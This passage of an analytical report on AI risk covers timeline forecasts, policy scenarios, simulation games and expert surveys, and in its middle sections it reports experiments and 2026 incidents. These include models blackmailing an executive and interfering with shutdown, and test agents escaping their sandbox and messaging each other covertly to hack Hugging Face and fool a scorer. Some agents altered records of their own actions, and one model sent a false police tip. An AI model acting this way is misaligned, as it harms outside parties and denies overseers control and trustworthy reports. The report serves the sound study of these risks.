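H₀ is the starting horizon (15 minutes, at an 80% success rate), T is the first doubling time (4.5 months) and α is the fraction by which each successive doubling time shrinks (0.1). When t reaches T/α, or 45 months, the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite, whatever the starting horizon. The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach ten working years (20,000 hours), roughly Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder. These times don't account for AI speeding up research.

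| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

On the superexponential curve, making AI sixty billion times worse at the start delays the result by only eight months. The result depends almost entirely on α, which the original model fixed at 10% with no uncertainty. With a 15-minute start, the result is 51 months if α is 5% and 28 months if α is 15%.

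The group paid titotal a $500 bounty, corrected some mistakes and dropped one of its arguments for the curve. It still defended the forecast as the least bad one available. Lifland's main argument is that AI will eventually do better than people at tasks of every length, which will make its horizon infinite, and a simple exponential never reaches infinity. Making already long tasks longer may also require fewer new skills, since someone who can carry out a 100-year project already has most of the skills needed for a 500-year one. titotal doubts that this holds for AI, because there are far more worked examples of short tasks to learn from, and because an amateur with tutorials might manage a week's work but not a year's.

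Lifland makes a fair case for some eventual acceleration, but the argument doesn't establish when it would happen. Lifland concedes that the shape of the curve is very hard to set and may be the method's biggest limitation. Later data give the curve little support. Its doubling time was supposed to shrink to about 2.6 months by November 2026, but METR reported about 3.6 months, much the same as in January. (METR's figure uses a 50% success rate and fits a longer period, so the comparison is loose.) Progress has still been faster than in the group's more cautious curve, which assumed a constant doubling time of 4.5 months.

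Other readers took positions in between. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, agrees that the curve is suspect but defends using imperfect models. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the criticism but finds that it sometimes demands too close a fit to past data.

The group's newer method relies less on the curve. It estimates how many times faster AI makes coding, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central values are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The speed-up minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The method's weak point is its estimate of today's speed-up. Anthropic's staff estimated 4, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027, while Kokotajlo's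 lower bound of 1.04 would push it back to spring 2030.

### A recommendation in story form

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario assumes that the United States makes wise choices, but all other countries have to behave believably, which includes cheating when it benefits them.

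Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to both scenarios, describes the agreement. The two countries control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The group estimates that this would account for 98.5% of chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. Both countries then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts, and use AI systems at that level to work on alignment. Even on this slower path, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

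Nobody can grade this story as a forecast, because its writers chose the most important events. Its detail is useful because it gives critics specific assumptions to dispute. A year-by-year account of a treaty has to estimate the share of chips that nobody can find, which a politician proposing a treaty can leave out. If the true hidden share were 10%, a secret project would have nearly seven times as much computing power as in the story, and the decade of safety might disappear.

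### Scenarios for testing policy

Public bodies usually write several shorter scenarios. Before the AI Safety Summit in 2023, the UK Government Office for Science prepared five for 2030. Its analysts began with five "critical uncertainties", important questions that nobody can yet answer: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. Each scenario combines different answers. Even three possible answers per question would give 243 combinations, so analysts choose a few that are coherent and very different from one another. The five UK scenarios range from "AI Disappoints" to "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge".

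The OECD's work on AI trajectories to 2030 has four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five, ranging from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. The centre chose them for variety as well as plausibility. It also sought informal feedback from other scenario projects, including AI 2027, so its scenarios are not fully independent of AI 2027.

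Officials use such sets of scenarios to look for policies that work in more than one future. Suppose a government plans to license the few companies that can train the most capable models. The rule might work well if those companies keep their models to themselves, whether AI turns out to be very powerful or only moderately so. It would achieve little if anyone could download an equally good model. Having found this weakness, the government can prepare for it without knowing how likely that future is.

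This is the main reason public bodies usually decline to give probabilities. Officials might also plan only for the most likely future if they were given numbers. Any exact combination of answers is also very unlikely, and five scenarios leave out most of the possibilities, so their probabilities would not add up to 100%.

But governments also have to set priorities. A finance ministry that can pay for either retraining workers or securing data centres, but not both, needs some idea of which problem is more likely. Without estimates of likelihood, readers may treat five scenarios as equally likely, which nobody intended. And because the writers never say how likely a scenario is, events can rarely show that they were wrong.

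### Simulation games

In a simulation game, players with different goals make the decisions that a single team of writers would make in a written scenario. In Intelligence Rising, a game developed by researchers in Britain and the United States, teams run governments and AI companies. They invest in research, products or safety, negotiate openly or in secret, and can spy on one another. Facilitators judge the more inventive moves, and dice rolls determine the results of uncertain ones.

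In 2024 the facilitators reported on 43 games held over four years. Teams tended to race. They often reached international agreements, but these came late and did not always last. Theft of AI systems could change the course of a game. Good outcomes nearly always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

The AI Futures Project's exercise starts closer to the intelligence explosion. Participants play political leaders, company executives and AI systems, so someone works out what a misaligned AI would do. The group runs the exercise for other organisations and lets them run it themselves.

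Games are good at revealing moves that a single writer would miss. How often an event happens in them is much weaker evidence of its real likelihood, because the designers partly determine it. Suppose the rules give a thief a one-in-six chance of stealing a model in each round. A team that tries in all six rounds of a game will succeed at least once in about 67% of games. A report that "theft occurred in two-thirds of games" would then only restate the odds built into the rules.

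The choice of players can also bias the results. People who volunteer for a game about AI catastrophe have usually thought about AI races and treaties already. They don't answer to shareholders or voters, they know the game will end the same day, and they may take a risk just to see what happens. A real president might be more cautious, or might not hear about the danger in time. Playing 43 games with similar rules and players reduces the effect of luck but not these biases.

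A better test would change one assumption at a time, for example by making theft harder or giving one team a longer lead, and would have diplomats play some games and engineers play others. If cooperation came late in every version, the cause would probably be the conflict of interests rather than a particular rule. Agreement between AI 2027 and the group's own games does not test this, because the group used the games to write the story.

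## Experiments and incidents in which AI systems acted outside their instructions

Researchers can put a real model into a situation like those in the power-seeking argument and record what it does, whereas in a simulation game a person decides what the misaligned AI does. Until 2026, nearly all the direct evidence about such behaviour came from these experiments. Since July 2026, it has also come from incidents in which models under test broke into other organisations' computers.

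### Blackmail and shutdown tests

The best-known experiment is Anthropic's 2025 study of what it calls *agentic misalignment*. The researchers had 16 leading models from several companies handle email at fictional firms. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. The blackmail stopped when the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models cancelled an emergency alert and left the executive to die.

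The Jerusalem Post reports that the models often disobeyed explicit instructions not to cause harm and behaved worse when they judged the situation to be real. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 7% of those where it wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers did not control which runs fell into which group, so this comparison is only suggestive.

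Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic later traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on survival, and that newer models no longer resort to blackmail. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since a developer can train away a behaviour in a famous test without removing its causes. In follow-up case studies in 2026, Anthropic describes agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript, in some cases apparently to protect another model. These are meant to give developers something concrete to measure, and they don't show how common the behaviour is.

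Other experiments test whether models let people switch them off. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, had models solve simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. After Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still interfered in 7 of 100. Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that the instructions were ambiguous, because Palisade had also told the models to finish the problems. When they told the models that the shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting it.

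Palisade then ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, using many different prompt wordings. Clearer wording reduced interference with shutdown, but some models still interfered up to 97% of the time in some conditions. A model trained to finish tasks might treat a shutdown as another obstacle, so these results could occur without any wish to survive.

### Criticism of the experiments

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that researchers in both fields relied on striking anecdotes, often worked without control conditions and read human motives into behaviour that had simpler explanations. Some of this criticism applies to the blackmail test. Its designers put the affair and the replacement side by side in a short set of emails and deliberately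 left the model few harmless ways to reach its goal. The model was trained on a lot of fiction and may just have continued the story as a thriller would.

The control runs answer part of the objection, because they show that the threat and the conflict affected the agent's behavior. Defenders can also reply that an agent with access to real email can do harm whatever its motive. But the motive matters for predicting when an agent will be dangerous. An agent that valued its own survival would be dangerous in many more situations than one that imitates thrillers, which is dangerous mainly when its situation resembles a thriller.

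Incidents have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Nobody scripted the temptation, but there is no control group either.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but some found ways to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

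The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first known note for other agents. |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access. |
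| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team opens an investigation. It later rebuilds the affected service, which happens to wipe the messages. |
| 8 July | Testing resumes, and agents set up a new message board. |
| 11 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI system has broken in. |
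| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved. |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the new message board, where they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

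The agents did all this to pass a benchmark. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that faults in the benchmark made impossible.

The agents worked out the test's secret answers within hours. They thought this was not enough, because the published paper on ExploitGym had led them to expect a scorer that also checked how they had found each answer. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* quotes a statement in which Hugging Face concluded that the agents had come to steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were found, so the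 agents gained nothing from the attack and could have submitted their answers days earlier.

The case resembles the earlier example of a delivery system that learns to make the log show on-time arrivals. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced them. This supports the first step of the power-seeking argument, that training can reward something other than what developers want.

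Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined in. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

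Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access that might be useful to the group. This is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence, because the same resources were useful to agents with very different tasks. But the agents did not behave as if they valued their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their chances of passing, and several crashed their own runs while gathering information for the others.

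At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample showed an interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% did so in small tests. In every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer rather than people. However, an altered record would also mislead a person who relied on it.

### How the attack came to light and what people concluded

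Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI tools, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents had broken in until a week later. The leaders who handled the outage in early July had not understood the messages seen in May.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In later experiments, the models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when given the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. The incident is therefore better evidence of how models behave in loosely supervised tests than of how they behave with ordinary users.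 It is still relevant to loss of control, because the newest and least understood models spend their first months in such tests.

OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted the internal research model behind most of the attack. In its August report, the company called the incident a "warning shot" and named four problems: cheating for rewards, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. One of the outside investigators writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that this might be the last such warning. Hugging Face staff, quoted by Willison (2026), explain that a human attacker could have found the same weaknesses, but AI agents try many more routes and replace failed ones much faster.

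Two other experts described the events in nearly the same way and disagreed mostly about whether the term "gone rogue" applied to the agents. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity researcher Alan Woodward says it did not, because the agents did what the test asked and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, accepts the term if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, since hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. He does not claim that the model had developed malicious goals.

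The outside investigation had limits that matter for these conclusions. Its three members spent six days at OpenAI and covered seven questions agreed with the company. OpenAI set the date range and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators could not run the main model, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI's account of the training is the only one. Nor did they examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

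### Anthropic's incidents and its change of mind

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and found that six of 141,006 test runs had led to break-ins at three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In each run, the model had to find a piece of hidden information in a fictional company's computers. It was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it access.

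- *Claude Opus 4.7* attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target, in four separate runs. It recognised that the company was real and continued anyway.
- *Claude Mythos 5* published a malicious software package in a public code repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
- *An internal research model* scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

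In July, Anthropic judged that these incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that judgment and admitted it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. But when researchers showed other copies the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier part of the run, those copies were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system.

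The researchers also reran the model from points midway through the incident, with edited evidence. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but it carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls the two faults *recklessness* and *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The research model's decision to stop also looks less impressive, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

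These experiments answer some of the criticism of the blackmail study because they start from a real event instead of an invented story and change one thing at a time. They also show that a model's written reasoning can make its behavior look less worrying than it is. Summerfield and colleagues warned against finding sinister motives in a model's words, but Anthropic had made the opposite mistake by taking an innocent explanation at face value.

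Anthropic then built a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models always wrote first that they were in a simulation, so their rate could differ in a real setting. Anthropic found no single cause in the models' training, and its pre-release tests had not predicted behaviour this serious.

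The company also found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. The UK's AI Security Institute also had an incident while testing Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute had not told the models to stay off the internet and was not sure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

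### Unintended actions on ordinary websites

In October, Anthropic reported milder incidents that did not depend on hacking tests. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a false tip written as if from someone who might have information about a case (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip*). The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

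Anthropic discovered on 28 September that one of its models had sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable, according to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The same report describes other cases in which models exploited basic coding flaws, submitted forms or got round fees and access limits. Several of these cases involved American government websites. Anthropic said the practical effects were minimal, and turned off internet access in all its internal testing.

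The company attributes most of these cases to "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip fits that description poorly. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) notes that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms. The model did roughly what its task called for and did not treat inventing evidence about a murder as wrong. Better judgment would have prevented the false tip, but a stricter response to obstacles probably would not have helped.

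Geo News also reports that OpenAI apologised in September because one of its agents had hacked an Australian health data portal. METR has collected 44 cases in which major developers' agents defied their users' wishes, escaped from a test environment or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Agents from more than one company have therefore behaved this way, but the rate is unknown because nobody knows how many agent runs the cases came from or how many others went unnoticed.

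### Forbidden means and lasting power

All the incidents in the table are Deviations on Apollo Research's scale. No disclosed loss comes near the scale's limit of about $1.4 billion, and each incident ended within days.

| Incident | What the AI was trying to do | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Pass a hacking test | Hugging Face cut off access. Agents continued inside OpenAI until it stopped the tests. |
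| Claude Opus 4.7 | Find hidden information | The runs finished, and Anthropic found them in a later review. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Find hidden information | The repository's own security removed the package after about an hour. Anthropic found the run later. |
| Internal research model | Find hidden information | The model stopped by itself. |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Find hidden information | Anthropic found the run about seven months later. |
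| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Carry out invented tasks on web pages | A spam filter caught the tip. Anthropic later stopped the testing process. |

Apollo's scale measures damage already done. It puts a false tip that a spam filter caught in the same class as a break-in by 700 agents, so it does little to help rank events of this size. The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels measure signs of worse to come, and they give a very different result. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* finds unauthorised acquisition of resources and goal misgeneralisation in the Hugging Face case, which would arguably reach Level 4 of 5 if altered records count as concealment.

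Whether an incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Stix and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the EU's looser wording could already cover an AI system that cheats on a test. The Hugging Face attack easily meets that standard, but not the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, because people had a clear way to regain control and used it.

In all the cases in the table, the AI systems used forbidden or reckless means to do what somebody had asked. Goals that end with the task are unlikely to sustain a takeover that takes years. An AI system that sought lasting power would do other things, such as keep access after its task had ended, copy itself to machines outside its developer's reach or influence the training of its successors. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks in its four break-ins, and no attempts to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents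 acquired far more access than they needed, but they used it mainly to beat the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face slowed when a large share of them finished their runs early on 12 July.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites the writer Samuel Hammond's similar distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a true rogue AI, which has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. It also asks whether the agents would have resisted being turned off if shutdown would have prevented them from getting a good score. The Palisade experiments suggest that some models might resist, at least when their instructions are ambiguous. The boundary between the two categories may therefore depend on the length of the task. An agent told to maximise a company's profits over ten years would have a reason to keep its access for that long, even if it had no goal of its own.

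In February, five months before the Hugging Face attack, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems show early signs of the relevant behaviour but lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control. OpenAI used stronger language in August, writing that current capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". However, OpenAI did not limit the term to cases where control would be impossible or extremely costly to regain, so the two statements differ less than their wording suggests.

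The report's judgment probably still holds under its own strict definition. Of its three conditions for active loss of control, the July agents had the opportunity, because OpenAI had reduced its safeguards, and a propensity to break rules to finish a task. They also had more capability than most observers expected, since they combined previously unknown flaws in several systems and divided the work among hundreds of agents. But they could not keep people from shutting them out once somebody had noticed, and there is no sign that they seriously tried. Nobody at OpenAI noticed until eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face.

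## Surveys that ask experts to weigh the pathways

The incidents of 2026 show what some AI systems have done, but they don't help much in judging which pathway is most likely to end in catastrophe. Several research teams have asked experts instead, usually by having them give a rating or a probability for each entry in a catalogue. A questionnaire has to be more precise than a catalogue, so its designers must decide which pathways to list, which outcome counts, and what respondents should do with an event that fits two entries. Each decision can change which pathway ranks highest.

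### Five scenarios and "other"

In August 2020, the organisers of an online survey wrote to 135 researchers at organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then say how likely it was that each of five scenarios had been responsible:

- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.
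- Many systems learn to seek influence and then fail catastrophically, as in the second part of Christiano's "What failure looks like".
- Many systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence over the future, as in the first part.
- People fight a war that would not have become a catastrophe without AI.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI outside such a war.

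A sixth option, "other scenarios", covered everything else.

These are conditional probabilities, so optimists and pessimists can give the same answers. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% might both attribute a tenth of that risk to war. Multiplying the two numbers gives each person's probability of an AI catastrophe through war, which is 0.1% for the first and 5% for the second.

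The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Although the five medians were close, hardly any respondents rated the scenarios about equally likely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave three or more scenarios a probability of 10% or less.

Similar medians can hide this kind of disagreement. Suppose six experts each give 60% to a different option and 8% to each of the other five. Every option then has a median of 8%, even though each expert has a clear favourite. The six medians also add up to only 48%. In the real survey they added up to at most 82.5%, and lopsided answers tend to produce totals below 100%.

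Respondents had little confidence in their own numbers. On a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die), the median was 2. The figure for "other" was high, and most of the scenarios that respondents described under that heading had no public write-up. This supports the suspicion that catalogues compiled from existing literature miss pathways, although some of those scenarios may have stayed unpublished because they were not very good.

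The way the scenarios were divided also affected the ranking. Three of the five involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave those three a combined probability of 50%. If the organisers had merged them into one entry, it would have ranked far above war and misuse. Splitting misuse into engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and permanent surveillance states would probably have made each of those look minor. The organisers reasonably chose the five scenarios that earlier discussions had made prominent, so a scenario's rank depends partly on how finely those discussions had divided the subject.

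### Fifteen million combinations

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, tried to depend less on ready-made stories. They divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as the speed of takeoff, the kind of race between developers and the quality of international governance. Each dimension has three or four possible conditions, and choosing one condition from each gives 15,116,544 combinations. (The paper counts 47 conditions, but its own formula has four dimensions with four conditions and ten with three, which makes 46.)

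Fifteen million scenarios were too many to rate, so the team asked people to rate each condition separately. It collected 79 sets of ratings for likelihood but only 42 for impact, which respondents found harder to judge because it required so much speculation. Some of the average scores are below.

| Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| AI arms race | 0.86 | 0.67 |
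| AI that seeks influence | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Moderate, uncontrolled takeoff | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Moderate, competitive takeoff | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Slow takeoff | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Fast takeoff had the highest impact score of any condition, but respondents thought it less likely than either of the moderate takeoff conditions. Multiplying impact by likelihood, as in a simple risk matrix, gives 0.58 for an arms race, 0.55 for influence-seeking AI and 0.40 for fast takeoff. In the 2020 survey, 69% of respondents had similarly lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since they entered the field. Researchers still worried about fast takeoff, but it made up a smaller share of their concern because they had more competing scenarios to worry about.

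The likelihood scores are not probabilities, even though Kilian and colleagues sometimes write them as percentages. Only one of the four takeoff conditions can happen, yet their scores add up to 1.88. Rescaling the four scores to add up to 1 would give fast takeoff a probability of 24%, not 45%. Respondents rated each condition against a general sense of "likely" or "unlikely", and the team had told them to rate each one independently.

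This became a problem when the team recombined the conditions into scenarios, because it scored each pair by averaging the two conditions' separate scores. Fast takeoff has a likelihood of 0.45 and "centralised" AI, controlled by one small group, has 0.38, so the pair gets about 0.42. That makes a fast takeoff with centralised AI likelier than centralised AI alone, which is impossible. If the scores were probabilities and the two conditions were independent, the pair would get 0.17. The error matters less here than it would in a forecast, because the team used the averages to group conditions into scenarios for further study. But a reader who treated them as probabilities would overestimate the likelihood of every detailed scenario in the set.

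Respondents with only basic knowledge of the field gave widely varying scores, while intermediate and expert respondents stayed closer to the mean. This closer agreement may reflect better judgment, or people who read the same papers may learn to give similar answers.

### The MIT Delphi study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked a much larger panel of 272 experts in 37 countries about all 24 subdomains of the MIT risk repository (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The results were published in June 2026.

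For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that it might cause over the next five years, once for each of two policy scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices but add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The severity scale covered ten areas of harm, three of which appear here in shortened form.

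| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
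| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

A loss of $50 billion falls in a gap between two levels of this scale. The team originally set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but a trial run with six experts showed that this was too low, because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The team raised the threshold but didn't add a sixth level to fill the gap, because the survey was already long.

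The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual. The next table shows the average probability for five of them and the number of experts who said they had relevant knowledge.

| Risk | Experts | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
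| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

Two other risks stayed above 10% with mitigations: environmental harm at 12%, and inequality and unemployment at 11%. Loss of human agency ended up between 5% and 10%, and so did multi-agent risks, such as collusion or cascading failures among AI systems. (All 24 risks stayed above 5% and only the five mentioned stayed above 10%.)

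The ranking in the table is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) overlaps with the one for competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%). These intervals account for chance differences in who was on the panel, but not for the possibility that the whole panel was wrong.

Mitigations appear to help much more with some risks than with others. Saeri and colleagues point out that the highest starting figures fell the most, possibly just because they had more room to fall. That can't explain why the figure for competitive dynamics fell by more than half and the one for power centralisation by about two-fifths, since the two started within two points of each other. A plausible reason is that governments could restrain a race with common rules, whereas the companies and officials who would have to disperse power are often the ones who hold it. One panellist called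 power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk". But different experts rated the two risks, and each had to guess which policies "pragmatic" covered, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

The panel also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. It rated AI users and members of the public as the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, as the most responsible. In the race model, companies skimp on safety even though they would share in the disaster, and they have even less reason to be careful if most of the harm falls on other people. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, adds that most established risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years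 as intolerable and require action.

### What counts as a catastrophe

In these results, "catastrophic" ranges from a loss of $100 billion to human extinction. The lower limit is a tenth of the threshold in Carlsmith's fourth premise and less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, experts were to use the highest level that a risk reached in any of the ten areas, so a cyberattack that costs $150 billion and kills nobody is in the same class as human extinction. The 17% for misalignment is therefore not an estimate of existential risk, and readers can't tell from it how much of the 17% the panel would assign to permanent harm.

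Experts may also have had different areas of harm in mind for different risks. The obvious measure for weapons is deaths, and for inequality it is probably money. For power centralisation it is probably authoritarian rule, which Saeri and colleagues concede might be closer in gravity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The ranking compares these risks on a single scale of severity, but nobody has established one that covers all ten areas.

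None of the ten areas directly concerns people's control over AI. If AI systems came to make all the important decisions while everybody stayed healthy and prosperous, an expert could record the loss only under rights or democratic norms. The five-year period also counts against slow pathways. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could take decades, so an expert who thought it nearly certain by 2060 could still give loss of human agency a low score for 2030. The relatively low figure for that risk is therefore weak evidence that the panel wasn't worried about it.

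The ranking of risks also depends on the statistic used. By average severity on a scale from 1 to 5, competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities tie at 3.49, and false information comes fifth at 3.44. Misalignment isn't in the top five, even though its chance of catastrophe is about 17%, compared with 12.8% for false information. This can happen because a hypothetical risk with equal chances of substantial and severe harm averages 3.5 with no chance of catastrophe, while one with a 60% chance of minor harm and a 40% chance of catastrophe averages 3.2. An official who prioritized risks by average severity would address the first before the second.

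These averages also treat every step on the scale as equal. The step from minor to substantial harm counts as one point, and so does the step from severe to catastrophic, although the second may involve a million times as many deaths.

### One event, several categories

The repository lists each risk under the single category that fits it best, but the categories overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI whose abilities could cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or malfunction. "Misalignment" covers AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's, possibly by using dangerous capabilities, so a takeover by misaligned AI would belong in both.

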